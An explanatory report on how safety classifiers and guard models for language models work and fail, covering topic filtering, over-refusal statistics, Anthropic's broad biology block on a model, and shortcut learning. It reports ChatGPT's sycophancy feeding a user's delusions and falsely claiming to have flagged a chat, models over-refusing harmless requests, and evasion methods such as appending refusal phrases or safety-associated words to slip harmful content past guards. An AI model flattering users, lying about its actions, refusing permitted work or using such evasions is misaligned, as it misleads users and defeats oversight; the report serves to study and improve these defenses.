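# Detecting unsafe behaviour in language models: beyond filtering by topic

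## What is topic-based filtering, and what is it meant to catch?

Topic-based filtering judges whether a text is safe by its subject. A topic-based filter flags text that contains words on a list or falls into a forbidden subject category, such as weapons, malware or self-harm. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these filters to keep people from getting help to commit violence or crimes, or to injure themselves. The filters are one kind of detector, which is any system that flags unsafe text, behaviour or training data. Many current detectors are guard models, which are language models that developers train to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe and run alongside the main model.

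Safety categories are often named after a subject, but their definitions can be narrower. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) sorts published categories by whether they concern the model's output or the user's intent. One entry, "Controlled / Regulated substances" from NVIDIA's Aegis categories, covers content that encourages or assists trafficking, use or illegal production, so it excludes a pharmacology lecture on the same substances. The paper classes the bans in Anthropic's usage policy as rules about intent, such as the ban on using the system to compromise computer networks. A filter that recognises only the subject is cruder than both kinds of rule, because it checks neither what the output encourages or assists nor what the user intends.

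### Five things a detector might judge

Suppose a fire investigator and an arsonist ask a chatbot the same question, word for word, about which traces petrol leaves in a burnt room. The investigator wants to find the traces, and the arsonist wants to avoid leaving them. A detector that reads only the question cannot tell the two people apart, however well it was trained. It would need context, which is everything outside the text that changes its meaning, including earlier turns, the chatbot's answer, the tools in use and who is asking.

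The subject, fire and its traces, is the same for both people, but a detector might also judge four other things: what the words are used to do, the user's intent, the operational content and the likely effect.

How words are used matters when an investigator pastes a suspect's written threat into the chat, because the text contains a threat but the investigator is not threatening anyone. Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses a name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about a word. Nobody has found an uncontroversial way to define the distinction exactly, and a writer can use and mention the same words at once, as when a newspaper reports that a law's wording, in the court's phrase, "makes no sense".

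In practice, detectors can mistake mentioning a harmful claim for making it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on replies that rebut hateful or false claims, often by repeating them. GPT-4, the best of the models tested, mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of the replies to misinformation. When asked whether the replies were themselves hateful or misinforming, it wrongly said yes for 9 and 10 per cent of them, respectively. A prompt that explained the distinction, gave examples and told the model to reason in steps cut these errors to 1.6 and 4.2 per cent. With that prompt, the share of real hate speech and real misinformation that the model caught also fell by a little over two percentage points.

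Intent is what the user means to do with the answer, as far as anyone can infer it. Operational content is detail that someone could act on to cause harm, as opposed to discussion of a harmful subject. Either can easily occur without the other. A user who asks how to commit a murder and escape punishment shows harmful intent, but the question contains no method. A chemistry handbook may include plenty of operational content without any harmful intent behind it.

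A request's likely effect is what would happen if the model answered it. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, distinguish this from alarming wording with the example of asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Harmful requests can also be worded blandly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, give the example of a user who wants to hide large "haircuts" in a valuation. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help with misrepresentation, but little in the wording would flag this to a detector without financial knowledge.

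An answer's effect also depends on more than its operational content. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends. They found that general answers that left out procedures were still unsafe at a high rate, because a general account can expose a mechanism or a weak point.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested whether four current models could keep these judgements apart when told to. They gave the models one criterion at a time: offensive surface wording, harmful intent, or operational content. They derived the correct labels from a separate model's scores for six features of each text. Five human annotators checked 200 of the texts, and their majority verdict matched the labels in 82 to 98 per cent of cases,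 depending on the criterion.

The models over-reacted to wording, including joking and quoted language. They did worst on texts where intent and operational content called for different labels. On such texts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, the best of the four models, GPT-5.2, got both labels right 17 per cent of the time, while random guessing would get 25 per cent. The models mostly gave the same label for both, as Llama 3.1 did when it marked both the intent and the content of the murder question unsafe. On three other collections the models scored between 22 and 53 per cent, so how badly they failed depends heavily on the material.

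### Two forms of unsafe behaviour

So far this section has dealt with assisted misuse, in which a user wants to do harm and the model helps. A model can also act badly without being asked, by flattering, deceiving or feeding a delusion, which this report calls unprompted misconduct. Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for both. One model holds simulated conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. Petri's list of behaviours includes cooperation with harmful requests, deception, encouragement of user delusion, and sycophancy, which means putting agreement above accuracy or praising excessively.

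Unprompted misconduct often has no recognisable subject, whereas assisted misuse tends to have one because people who want a weapon or malware usually have to mention it. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, by Wilkins, describes how Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, became convinced over a long series of chats with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. No list of hazardous topics includes mathematics. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI, its developer.

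Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the transcript through detectors that OpenAI had built to measure sycophancy and related behaviour. Futurism reports that they marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement". Detectors that examined the model's conduct could therefore pick up a signal, but a high rate in one disastrous conversation does not show how often they would flag ordinary friendly chat.

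There have been other cases like Brooks's. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Nine of the 19 logs involved novel pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. This figure is approximate because a language model did most of the labelling, and its labels matched those of human raters about 78 per cent of the time.

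Some of the logs did include subjects that filters cover. The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 in which they expressed violent ones. Together these were about four in every ten thousand messages, so a filter for suicide and violence would have had very little to detect for most of the time that the harm was building up.

Checking facts would not catch everything that topic filters miss either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user, who updates every belief by the rules of probability, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead that user into false beliefs. Reducing the chatbot's factual errors is not enough to prevent this.

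In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 such users and had current models write the next reply. Every model still showed some delusional and sycophantic behaviour, but less than in the original transcripts.

### Where a detector can stand

Developers can apply a detector to the training data, the prompt, the answer, the whole conversation, or the actions of an agent.

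A detector applied to training data removes or marks documents before the model learns from them. A detector applied to prompts can stop a request before the model answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model from the company Astroware AI, checks prompts in this way. A prompt detector's warnings are easy to act on because nothing has gone wrong yet, but it can flag legitimate requests about dangerous topics, such as a fire investigator's question about arson. It also cannot catch unprompted misconduct, in which the model gives a bad reply to an innocent prompt.

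A detector can check the answer for operational content, since that is where it would appear. Some of these detectors, called exchange classifiers, read the answer together with its prompt. A single exchange may still not be enough to detect harms that build up slowly. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a detector for one-sided emotional bonds between users and chatbots. The detector assesses each new prompt and each new answer in light of the whole preceding dialogue.

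Agents are models that use tools, for example to run code or search private records. A detector for agents has to examine their actions as well as their text. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that a harmful prompt that once led only to unsafe text may now trigger further actions or expose sensitive information.

### How to measure a detector

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes, here "safe" or "unsafe". Most classifiers first give each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and their operators choose a threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a prompt that scores 0.6 but not one that scores 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag both. It would catch more unsafe items but also raise more false alarms.

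In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 100 are unsafe. A detector flags 90 of the unsafe prompts and 36 of the safe ones, for a total of 126. The usual measures then have the following values.

| Measure | What it gives | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of safe items that the detector flags | 36 of 900, or 4% |
| False negative rate | Share of unsafe items that it misses | 10 of 100, or 10% |
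| Recall | Share of unsafe items that it catches | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that really are unsafe | 90 of 126, or 71% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R) | 0.80 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores above a randomly chosen safe one. It doesn't require a fixed threshold. If two unsafe prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three safe prompts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the unsafe prompt scores higher in five of the six unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

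Precision and F1 depend on how common unsafe items are, so scores from one test can mislead when applied elsewhere. The same detector wrongly flags 4 per cent of safe prompts and misses 10 per cent of unsafe ones. Given 100,000 prompts of which 100 are unsafe, it would still catch 90 of the unsafe prompts, but it would also flag 3,996 safe ones. Its precision would fall from 71 per cent to about 2 per cent, and its F1 from 0.80 to 0.04.

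The example's error rates are close to real ones. By its developer's figures, the smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* averages a false positive rate of 4.3 per cent, a false negative rate of 9.5 per cent and an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 across seven public test sets. The F1 would be much lower in traffic where unsafe prompts are rare.

Other guard models miss far more on other tests. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports false negative rates of 34.5 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2 per cent for ShieldGemma. It also shows why a low false positive rate is weak evidence of quality. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model, raised few false alarms but failed to flag a plainly exclusionary, slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

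### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that is safe to answer. The user sees this false positive whether a separate detector blocks the request or the model declines because of its training. XSTest, the first test built for the problem, consists of 250 safe prompts worded like dangerous ones. Across the 32 models tested on OR-Bench, a later set of 80,000 prompts, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

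Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off among 12 openly available models, using requests whose wording and likely effect they varied separately. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 65 per cent of the harmless requests in their over-refusal measure and gave unsafe answers to about 18 per cent of the harmful ones. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 refused about 9 per cent of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to about 84 per cent of the harmful ones. The two models differed mainly in how readily they refused, and neither separated harmful requests from harmless ones very well.

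Refusal rates vary even more widely among more recent models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts came in sets of three, which applied the same task to a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. Since a third of the prompts were benign, the model with the highest rate must have refused more than four in five of the benign prompts.

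Counting refusals does not show which model is safest, though. Weidener and colleagues also computed Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, so a model scores well only if it refuses the prompts it should and answers the rest. Grok 4.20 had the highest J but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower on J than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dual-use prompts.

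## How do topic classifiers work, and when are they good enough?

A topic classifier compares a text with a written list of hazards and labels it safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for today's guard models in 2023. It introduced the use of an instruction-following language model to sort prompts and answers by a list of risks, according to *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026).

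### From a list of hazards to a verdict

Developers give each category on the list a name and usually a short description. In Llama Guard and its successors, the list goes into the model's input alongside the text under review, which may be a prompt, an answer or both. The model then writes its verdict as text. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "unsafe, S1: Violent Crimes" from Llama Guard 3 Vision, a version that also reads images. The service rejects the request, and the user sees an error message naming the category.

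A language model writes by assigning a probability to every word that could come next, so the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as the text's score. Suppose the model gives the fire investigator's question about petrol traces raw scores of 1.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe". The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probability of "unsafe" is then 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1.65), or 0.62, so an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would block the question.

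GLiGuard, a guard model built by Zaratiana and colleagues, takes the category list and the text together as input and scores every category in a single pass, without generating text. It has 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the guard models they compared it with have 7 to 27 billion. GLiGuard gives each of its 14 harm categories a separate probability and assigns every category that reaches 0.5, so one text can fall under several.

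GLiGuard also gives each prompt an overall safe-or-unsafe label, but any harm category that counts makes the prompt unsafe regardless of that label. For prompts, this rule can only add blocks, which may fall on unsafe prompts that were wrongly labelled safe or on prompts that really are safe. On five test sets of prompts, GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7 out of 100, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger models and 82.5 for Llama Guard 4. A guard model can therefore come close to the leading ones on these tests with little computing power.

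In 2025 the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models released Qwen3Guard, which adds a third label, "controversial", for texts whose verdict depends on the operator's policy. The operator still has to decide whether to allow or block these texts. A children's homework app might block them all, while a newspaper's research tool might allow them.

Most hazard categories contain both harmful and legitimate requests. Police officers and hunters ask about weapons, security analysts ask about malware, and worried parents ask about self-harm. In biology the same laboratory work can serve both purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists make live vaccines by growing the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier could categorise every request correctly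 and still block vaccine researchers along with weapon makers.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all of biology

The most complete public account of a topic classifier in use is for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Fable 5 was then the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available. Separate, smaller AI systems checked whether requests involved a few sensitive subjects, including biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes these classifiers as triggering when they detect "topics" related to those areas.

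When a classifier fired, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and its launch announcement describes it as a far better experience than an outright refusal. But developers who reached Fable 5 through their own software got a block unless they had set up the fallback themselves.

Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of queries related to biological weapons. In the launch announcement, it said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with highly risky research, and because models had become better at practical scientific work.

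One exercise in the *System Card* shows what worried the company. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. They used Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

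Six teams are too few to support firm conclusions, and the task was beneficial. But the exercise is relevant to whether the model can replace scarce experts, whose shortage is one of the main barriers to making new biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace world-leading specialists across most of that work, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams.

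Anthropic wanted a stronger block because of these risks, and it made the block so broad because it wanted to release the model quickly. A classifier needs repeated rounds of training and testing before it can separate dangerous biology from the rest, and skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad block let people in other fields use Fable 5 in the meantime.

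### How much the launch version blocked

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure covers all the classifiers together, and each session may contain many queries. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported an estimate of 0.03 per cent of traffic for a separate restriction on AI development work.

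A classifier's average block rate across all users doesn't show how often it blocks biologists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from independent testers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56 per cent when Vals AI counted them as failures.

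*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test from June 2026, shows which subjects triggered blocks. The tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions that Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
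| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The tester stressed that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but the gap is only four questions and could be chance. The bigger contrast is between biology and subjects far from it, which the classifier never blocked, so it was good at recognising its subject. Anthropic had set out to block almost all biology, so it had accepted false positives like the giraffe question in advance. None of the computer security questions were blocked, even though Vals AI met near-total refusal in that subject. The tester suggested, but could not confirm, that this was because exam questions test knowledge, while the cybersecurity classifier looked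 for requests to carry out an attack.

Safeguards also blocked work that barely involved biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), he describes asking Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of salmon in another programming language. The safeguards immediately flagged the request and gave him the option of sending it to Opus 4.8. Earlier Opus models had already helped him with several similar rewrites.

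*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

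### What the August revision changed

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules on what to block and allow, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the constitution and retrained the classifier. In its own tests across its products, the company found about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks.

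Fable 5 now answers far more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and it gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, gives the same advice for versions 5.1 and 5.2. The page says that a large fraction of dual-use biology queries are blocked, so some dual-use requests are still allowed.

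Anthropic also kept what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier still blocks. If biology requests are ordered from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with dual-use research in between, the classifier's boundary at launch was far towards the harmless end. The revision moved it closer to the dual-use requests, but still short of them. An attacker who makes a dangerous request look slightly more innocent may therefore still be blocked. Anthropic says that blocking some harmless requests near the boundary is inevitable.

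Classifiers can also wrongly block a request because of text the user did not write. According to the help page, they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Anthropic also charges users for some blocked biology requests, which is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It explains that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but does not give the rates.

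If the new classifier still catches every harmful and dual-use request that the launch version caught, then at least 85 per cent of the old fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable, and the launch version's precision was at most 15 per cent. If the new classifier misses some of the harmful or dual-use requests, then part of the 85 per cent reduction is lost protection. The number of fallbacks doesn't show which is the case, so the revision is hard to judge without a false negative rate.

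### What is known about misses

Anthropic has published little on how often the biology classifier misses content it should catch. When it announced the revision, the company wrote that it had verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not give a rate or describe the test.

Anthropic has been more specific about cybersecurity. When a report from Amazon described a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and said that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The table of contents in the *System Card* lists robustness tests of the cybersecurity safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute, bug bounty participants and other outside testers, but it has no matching heading for biology.

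In October 2026 Anthropic said that an automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human entry from its bug bounties in all 24 comparisons on its biological weapons classifiers. This is indirect evidence of how well the classifiers work, because it compares the attackers with each other and doesn't measure what share of harmful requests would get through.

Publishing more could help attackers, and Anthropic gives this as one reason for removing details from its public safety plans. A false negative rate is also harder to measure than a false positive rate. People complain when their harmless requests are blocked, as Patro did, but someone who gets help with a weapon has good reason to keep quiet. So developers have to write harmful test requests themselves, and they need a lot of them. If a classifier catches all 300 requests in a random sample, its true miss rate could still be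 as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This estimate applies to real attacks only if attackers' requests resemble the sample.

A classifier can also only catch unsafe content in traffic that passes through it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, before Fable 5 came out. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, where contractors talk to models to help improve them. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. The classifiers themselves had not malfunctioned, so testing their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

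### When a broad block is worth its cost

Whether a crude block makes sense depends on how likely harm is and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. An operator who wants the lower expected cost should therefore block when

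p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B ÷ (B + H).

When H equals B, the right-hand side of the second form is 0.5, so a guard model with a threshold of 0.5 weights a miss and a wrong block equally. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold should be 0.01. This assumes that the model's score is a true probability, meaning that about 62 per cent of texts scoring 0.62 are unsafe. Guard models do not guarantee this. Zaratiana and colleagues noticed overconfident predictions in their early experiments and adjusted the training to reduce them.

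In a subject such as biology, the share of requests that are harmful, p, is very small. Suppose it is one in 100,000. Blocking the whole subject then wrongly blocks 99,999 requests for every harmful one it stops, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a harmful answer, H, is more than about 100,000 times the harm from a wrong block, B. If a wrong block costs a user £1 worth of time and trouble, each harmful answer prevented must be one that would have done more than about £100,000 of damage.

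A biological attack could cost vastly more than that, but H is the expected damage from one answer. This is lower because most people who want such a weapon would fail even with help, and some of what they need is available elsewhere. In an invented example, an attack would cost £10 billion. If one answer raises the chance of the attack by one in a million, H is £10,000 and the block is not worth its cost. If the answer raises the chance by one in 10,000, H is £1 million and the block is worth ten times its cost. Nobody can measure this increase in probability well, yet small changes in it reverse the decision. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on its evidence on uplift, meaning help that people could not get from other sources.

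With a fallback, the user still gets an answer, so B is only the difference in value between Fable 5's answer and the older model's. If the older model's answer is nine-tenths as useful, B is a tenth of what it would be with an outright refusal, and H needs to be only about 10,000 times the value of a full answer. H is also smaller, because it includes only the harm Fable 5 could add beyond what the older model makes possible. For the giraffe question, B is close to zero because Opus 4.8 can answer it well.

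A more precise classifier raises p among the requests it still blocks. Suppose ten out of a million biology requests are harmful. A classifier that recognises only the subject must treat all of them alike, with p at one in 100,000. A better classifier might pick out 850,000 harmless everyday questions. Letting these through removes 85 per cent of the wrong blocks without reducing safety. Among the remaining 150,000 requests, p rises to one in 15,000, so blocking them is justified once H is about 15,000 times B.

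If one of the ten harmful requests is instead hidden among the everyday questions, releasing that group avoids about 850,000 wrong blocks but lets one harmful request through. This is worthwhile only if H is less than about 850,000 times B. A single miss in a million requests can therefore determine whether a revision like Anthropic's was wise, and Anthropic has not published a figure that would reveal such a miss.

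Blocking a whole subject is rational when one harmful answer could contribute to a catastrophe, the model offers help that people cannot get elsewhere, and no available classifier can separate the dangerous requests from the rest. The case for blocking is stronger if blocked users have a good substitute. Biology on Fable 5 in June 2026 plausibly met these conditions, but the case for keeping the block weakened once Anthropic could train a better classifier.

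A topic classifier can be good enough when blocking the whole topic does almost no harm. A bank whose chatbot answers questions about accounts can block every question about pathogens without inconveniencing its customers. But blocking every question about self-harm would do more harm than good. Much of the information is easy to find elsewhere, so blocking it prevents less harm, and a block may turn away someone who is looking for support, which is a very serious harm.

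B also varies within biology, and the remaining fallbacks affect the people who lose the most from them. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to help the world lies in biology and medicine. A student who gets an answer from Opus 5 loses very little, but a team developing a drug may lose weeks of progress. H has to be far larger to justify blocking such a team's requests, unless Anthropic can confirm who its members are, which it has begun to do by offering access to verified researchers.

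## Why do safety classifiers end up reacting to words?

Fable 5 blocked the exam question about giraffes because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all of biology. Many other detectors flag harmless text by accident. Their developers wanted them to recognise harm, but the detectors learned to recognise words that often appear with it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the reason for it.

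### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on four prompts.

| Prompt | Contains "petrol" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Help me burn down a rival's shop with petrol | Yes | Unsafe |
| I want to set my ex's car alight with petrol | Yes | Unsafe |
| Help me plan a birthday party | No | Safe |
| Which train goes to Leeds? | No | Safe |

The first two prompts are unsafe because the users want to commit arson, but the word "petrol" separates the two classes just as well.

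The simplest classifier has a constant b and a weight w for the word "petrol". Its total t is b + w for a prompt that contains the word and b for any other, and its score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t). The training error on each prompt is −ln of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Training starts with b and w at 0, so every prompt scores 0.5 and the average error is 0.69. With b = −2 and w = 4, the unsafe prompts score 0.88, the safe ones score 0.12, and the average error falls to 0.13.

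Training moves towards such values in small steps. Unsafe prompts are labelled 1 and safe prompts 0, and each step changes w in proportion to the label minus the score, summed over the prompts that contain "petrol". The first sum is (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5) = 1, so w rises. It keeps rising because only safe prompts containing "petrol" could lower it, and there are none.

If a fire investigator then asks which traces petrol leaves in a burnt room, the classifier scores the question 0.88 and flags it. Detecting the wish to burn something would have worked equally well on the four prompts, but the word is much easier to learn.

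Adding the investigator's question to the training data, labelled safe, changes this. A classifier that uses only the word must give all three petrol prompts the same score. A score of two-thirds minimises its error, but the average over the five prompts is still at least 0.38, while a classifier that recognised intent could still get close to zero. If such exceptions are rare, though, recognising intent reduces the error only slightly. When 100 unsafe prompts and one safe prompt contain the word, a classifier that relies on it can have an average error of only about 0.06 on those prompts.

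### Blocklists and identity terms

A word blocklist flags every text that contains a listed word, even if the text is harmless. Its developers can at least read the list and delete an entry. A trained classifier learns its associations from data, and its developers may not know what they are.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports such an association in a classifier for toxic comments, meaning comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier was trained on 127,820 human-labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

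The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. In the researchers' test data, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, a comment containing the word had about a 58 per cent chance of being toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005, by Bayes' rule). *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives almost the same figure from a direct count, in which 57.4 per cent of the 868 comments containing the word were toxic. Treating the word as a sign of toxicity therefore reduced training error, even though about 370 of those comments were harmless.

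The classifier would still have learned this even if the raters had labelled every comment correctly. Dixon and colleagues explain that their model could take context into account, but had too few training examples to produce an error signal that would make it do so.

They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, so that comments containing each overrepresented identity term were toxic no more often than comments in general. On 77,000 artificial sentences that combined identity terms with friendly or hostile templates, the average AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the improvement came from balancing the examples. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

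Changing a single word can change how a classifier labels a sentence. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers marked "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic.

### Question words as a sign of safety

Guard models are much larger than those early classifiers and start from language models that can follow context, but their training sets contain shortcuts too. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined the training data of WildGuard, a widely used open guard model. They scored how strongly each word w goes with each label y using local mutual information:

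LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) ÷ p(y)).

The first factor favours common words, and the second favours words that make the label more likely than usual. The five items most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Language models had written much of the data, and they tended to phrase safe prompts as questions and harmful ones as commands.

The researchers then made meaningless lists from the 100 words most associated with harm. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally rejected more of these lists as the number of words grew, which did not happen with lists of random words. Words associated with safety had the opposite effect, making the classifiers miss more harmful prompts. In a test on 683 harmful prompts with these words, NemoGuard missed 135 and WildGuard missed 20, compared with the roughly 40 and 5 implied by their normal recall on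 the same benchmark.

WildGuard does more than count words, however. XSTest contains harmful prompts as well as safe ones worded like dangerous ones. Safety-associated words make up 36 per cent of the harmful prompts and 29 per cent of the safe ones, so a classifier that only counted those words would do badly. WildGuard flagged 91.5 per cent of the harmful prompts, and 98.4 per cent of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

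The shortcut of reacting to harm-associated words also produces some correct verdicts. Tasawong and colleagues estimated its effect by running WildGuard on prompts with their words shuffled, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. They then subtracted that output from WildGuard's output on the original prompts. Subtracting the full effect raised average precision on six benchmarks from 69.2 to 75.0 per cent, but recall fell from 93.6 to 86.3 per cent because removing the shortcut doesn't make the classifier better at understanding prompts.

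### Refusal phrases as a sign of safety

Guard models that check answers can learn a different shortcut, which is to treat refusals as safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that WildGuard's training set has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In the training set of GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning first, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

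This imbalance arises because developers often collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful answers from models without such training. A real answer can contain both a refusal phrase and harmful content, but the training data has few or no such answers.

Feng and colleagues tested whether adding a refusal phrase to an otherwise unchanged harmful answer would change a guard model's verdict to harmless. At least one of three phrases changed WildGuard's verdict for 37.7 per cent of 282 harmful answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for neutral sentences. The rates for the two sizes of GuardReasoner were 21.7 and 16.0 per cent. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also had this weakness, and smaller versions were generally worse.

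Two other guards had rates of only 5.6 and 4.9 per cent, close to their rates for neutral sentences. Their training data came from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, which includes 5,200 extra safe answers that explain a danger or offer other help as well as ones that refuse. The guards differ in other ways, but their low rates are consistent with the imbalance in the data causing the shortcut.

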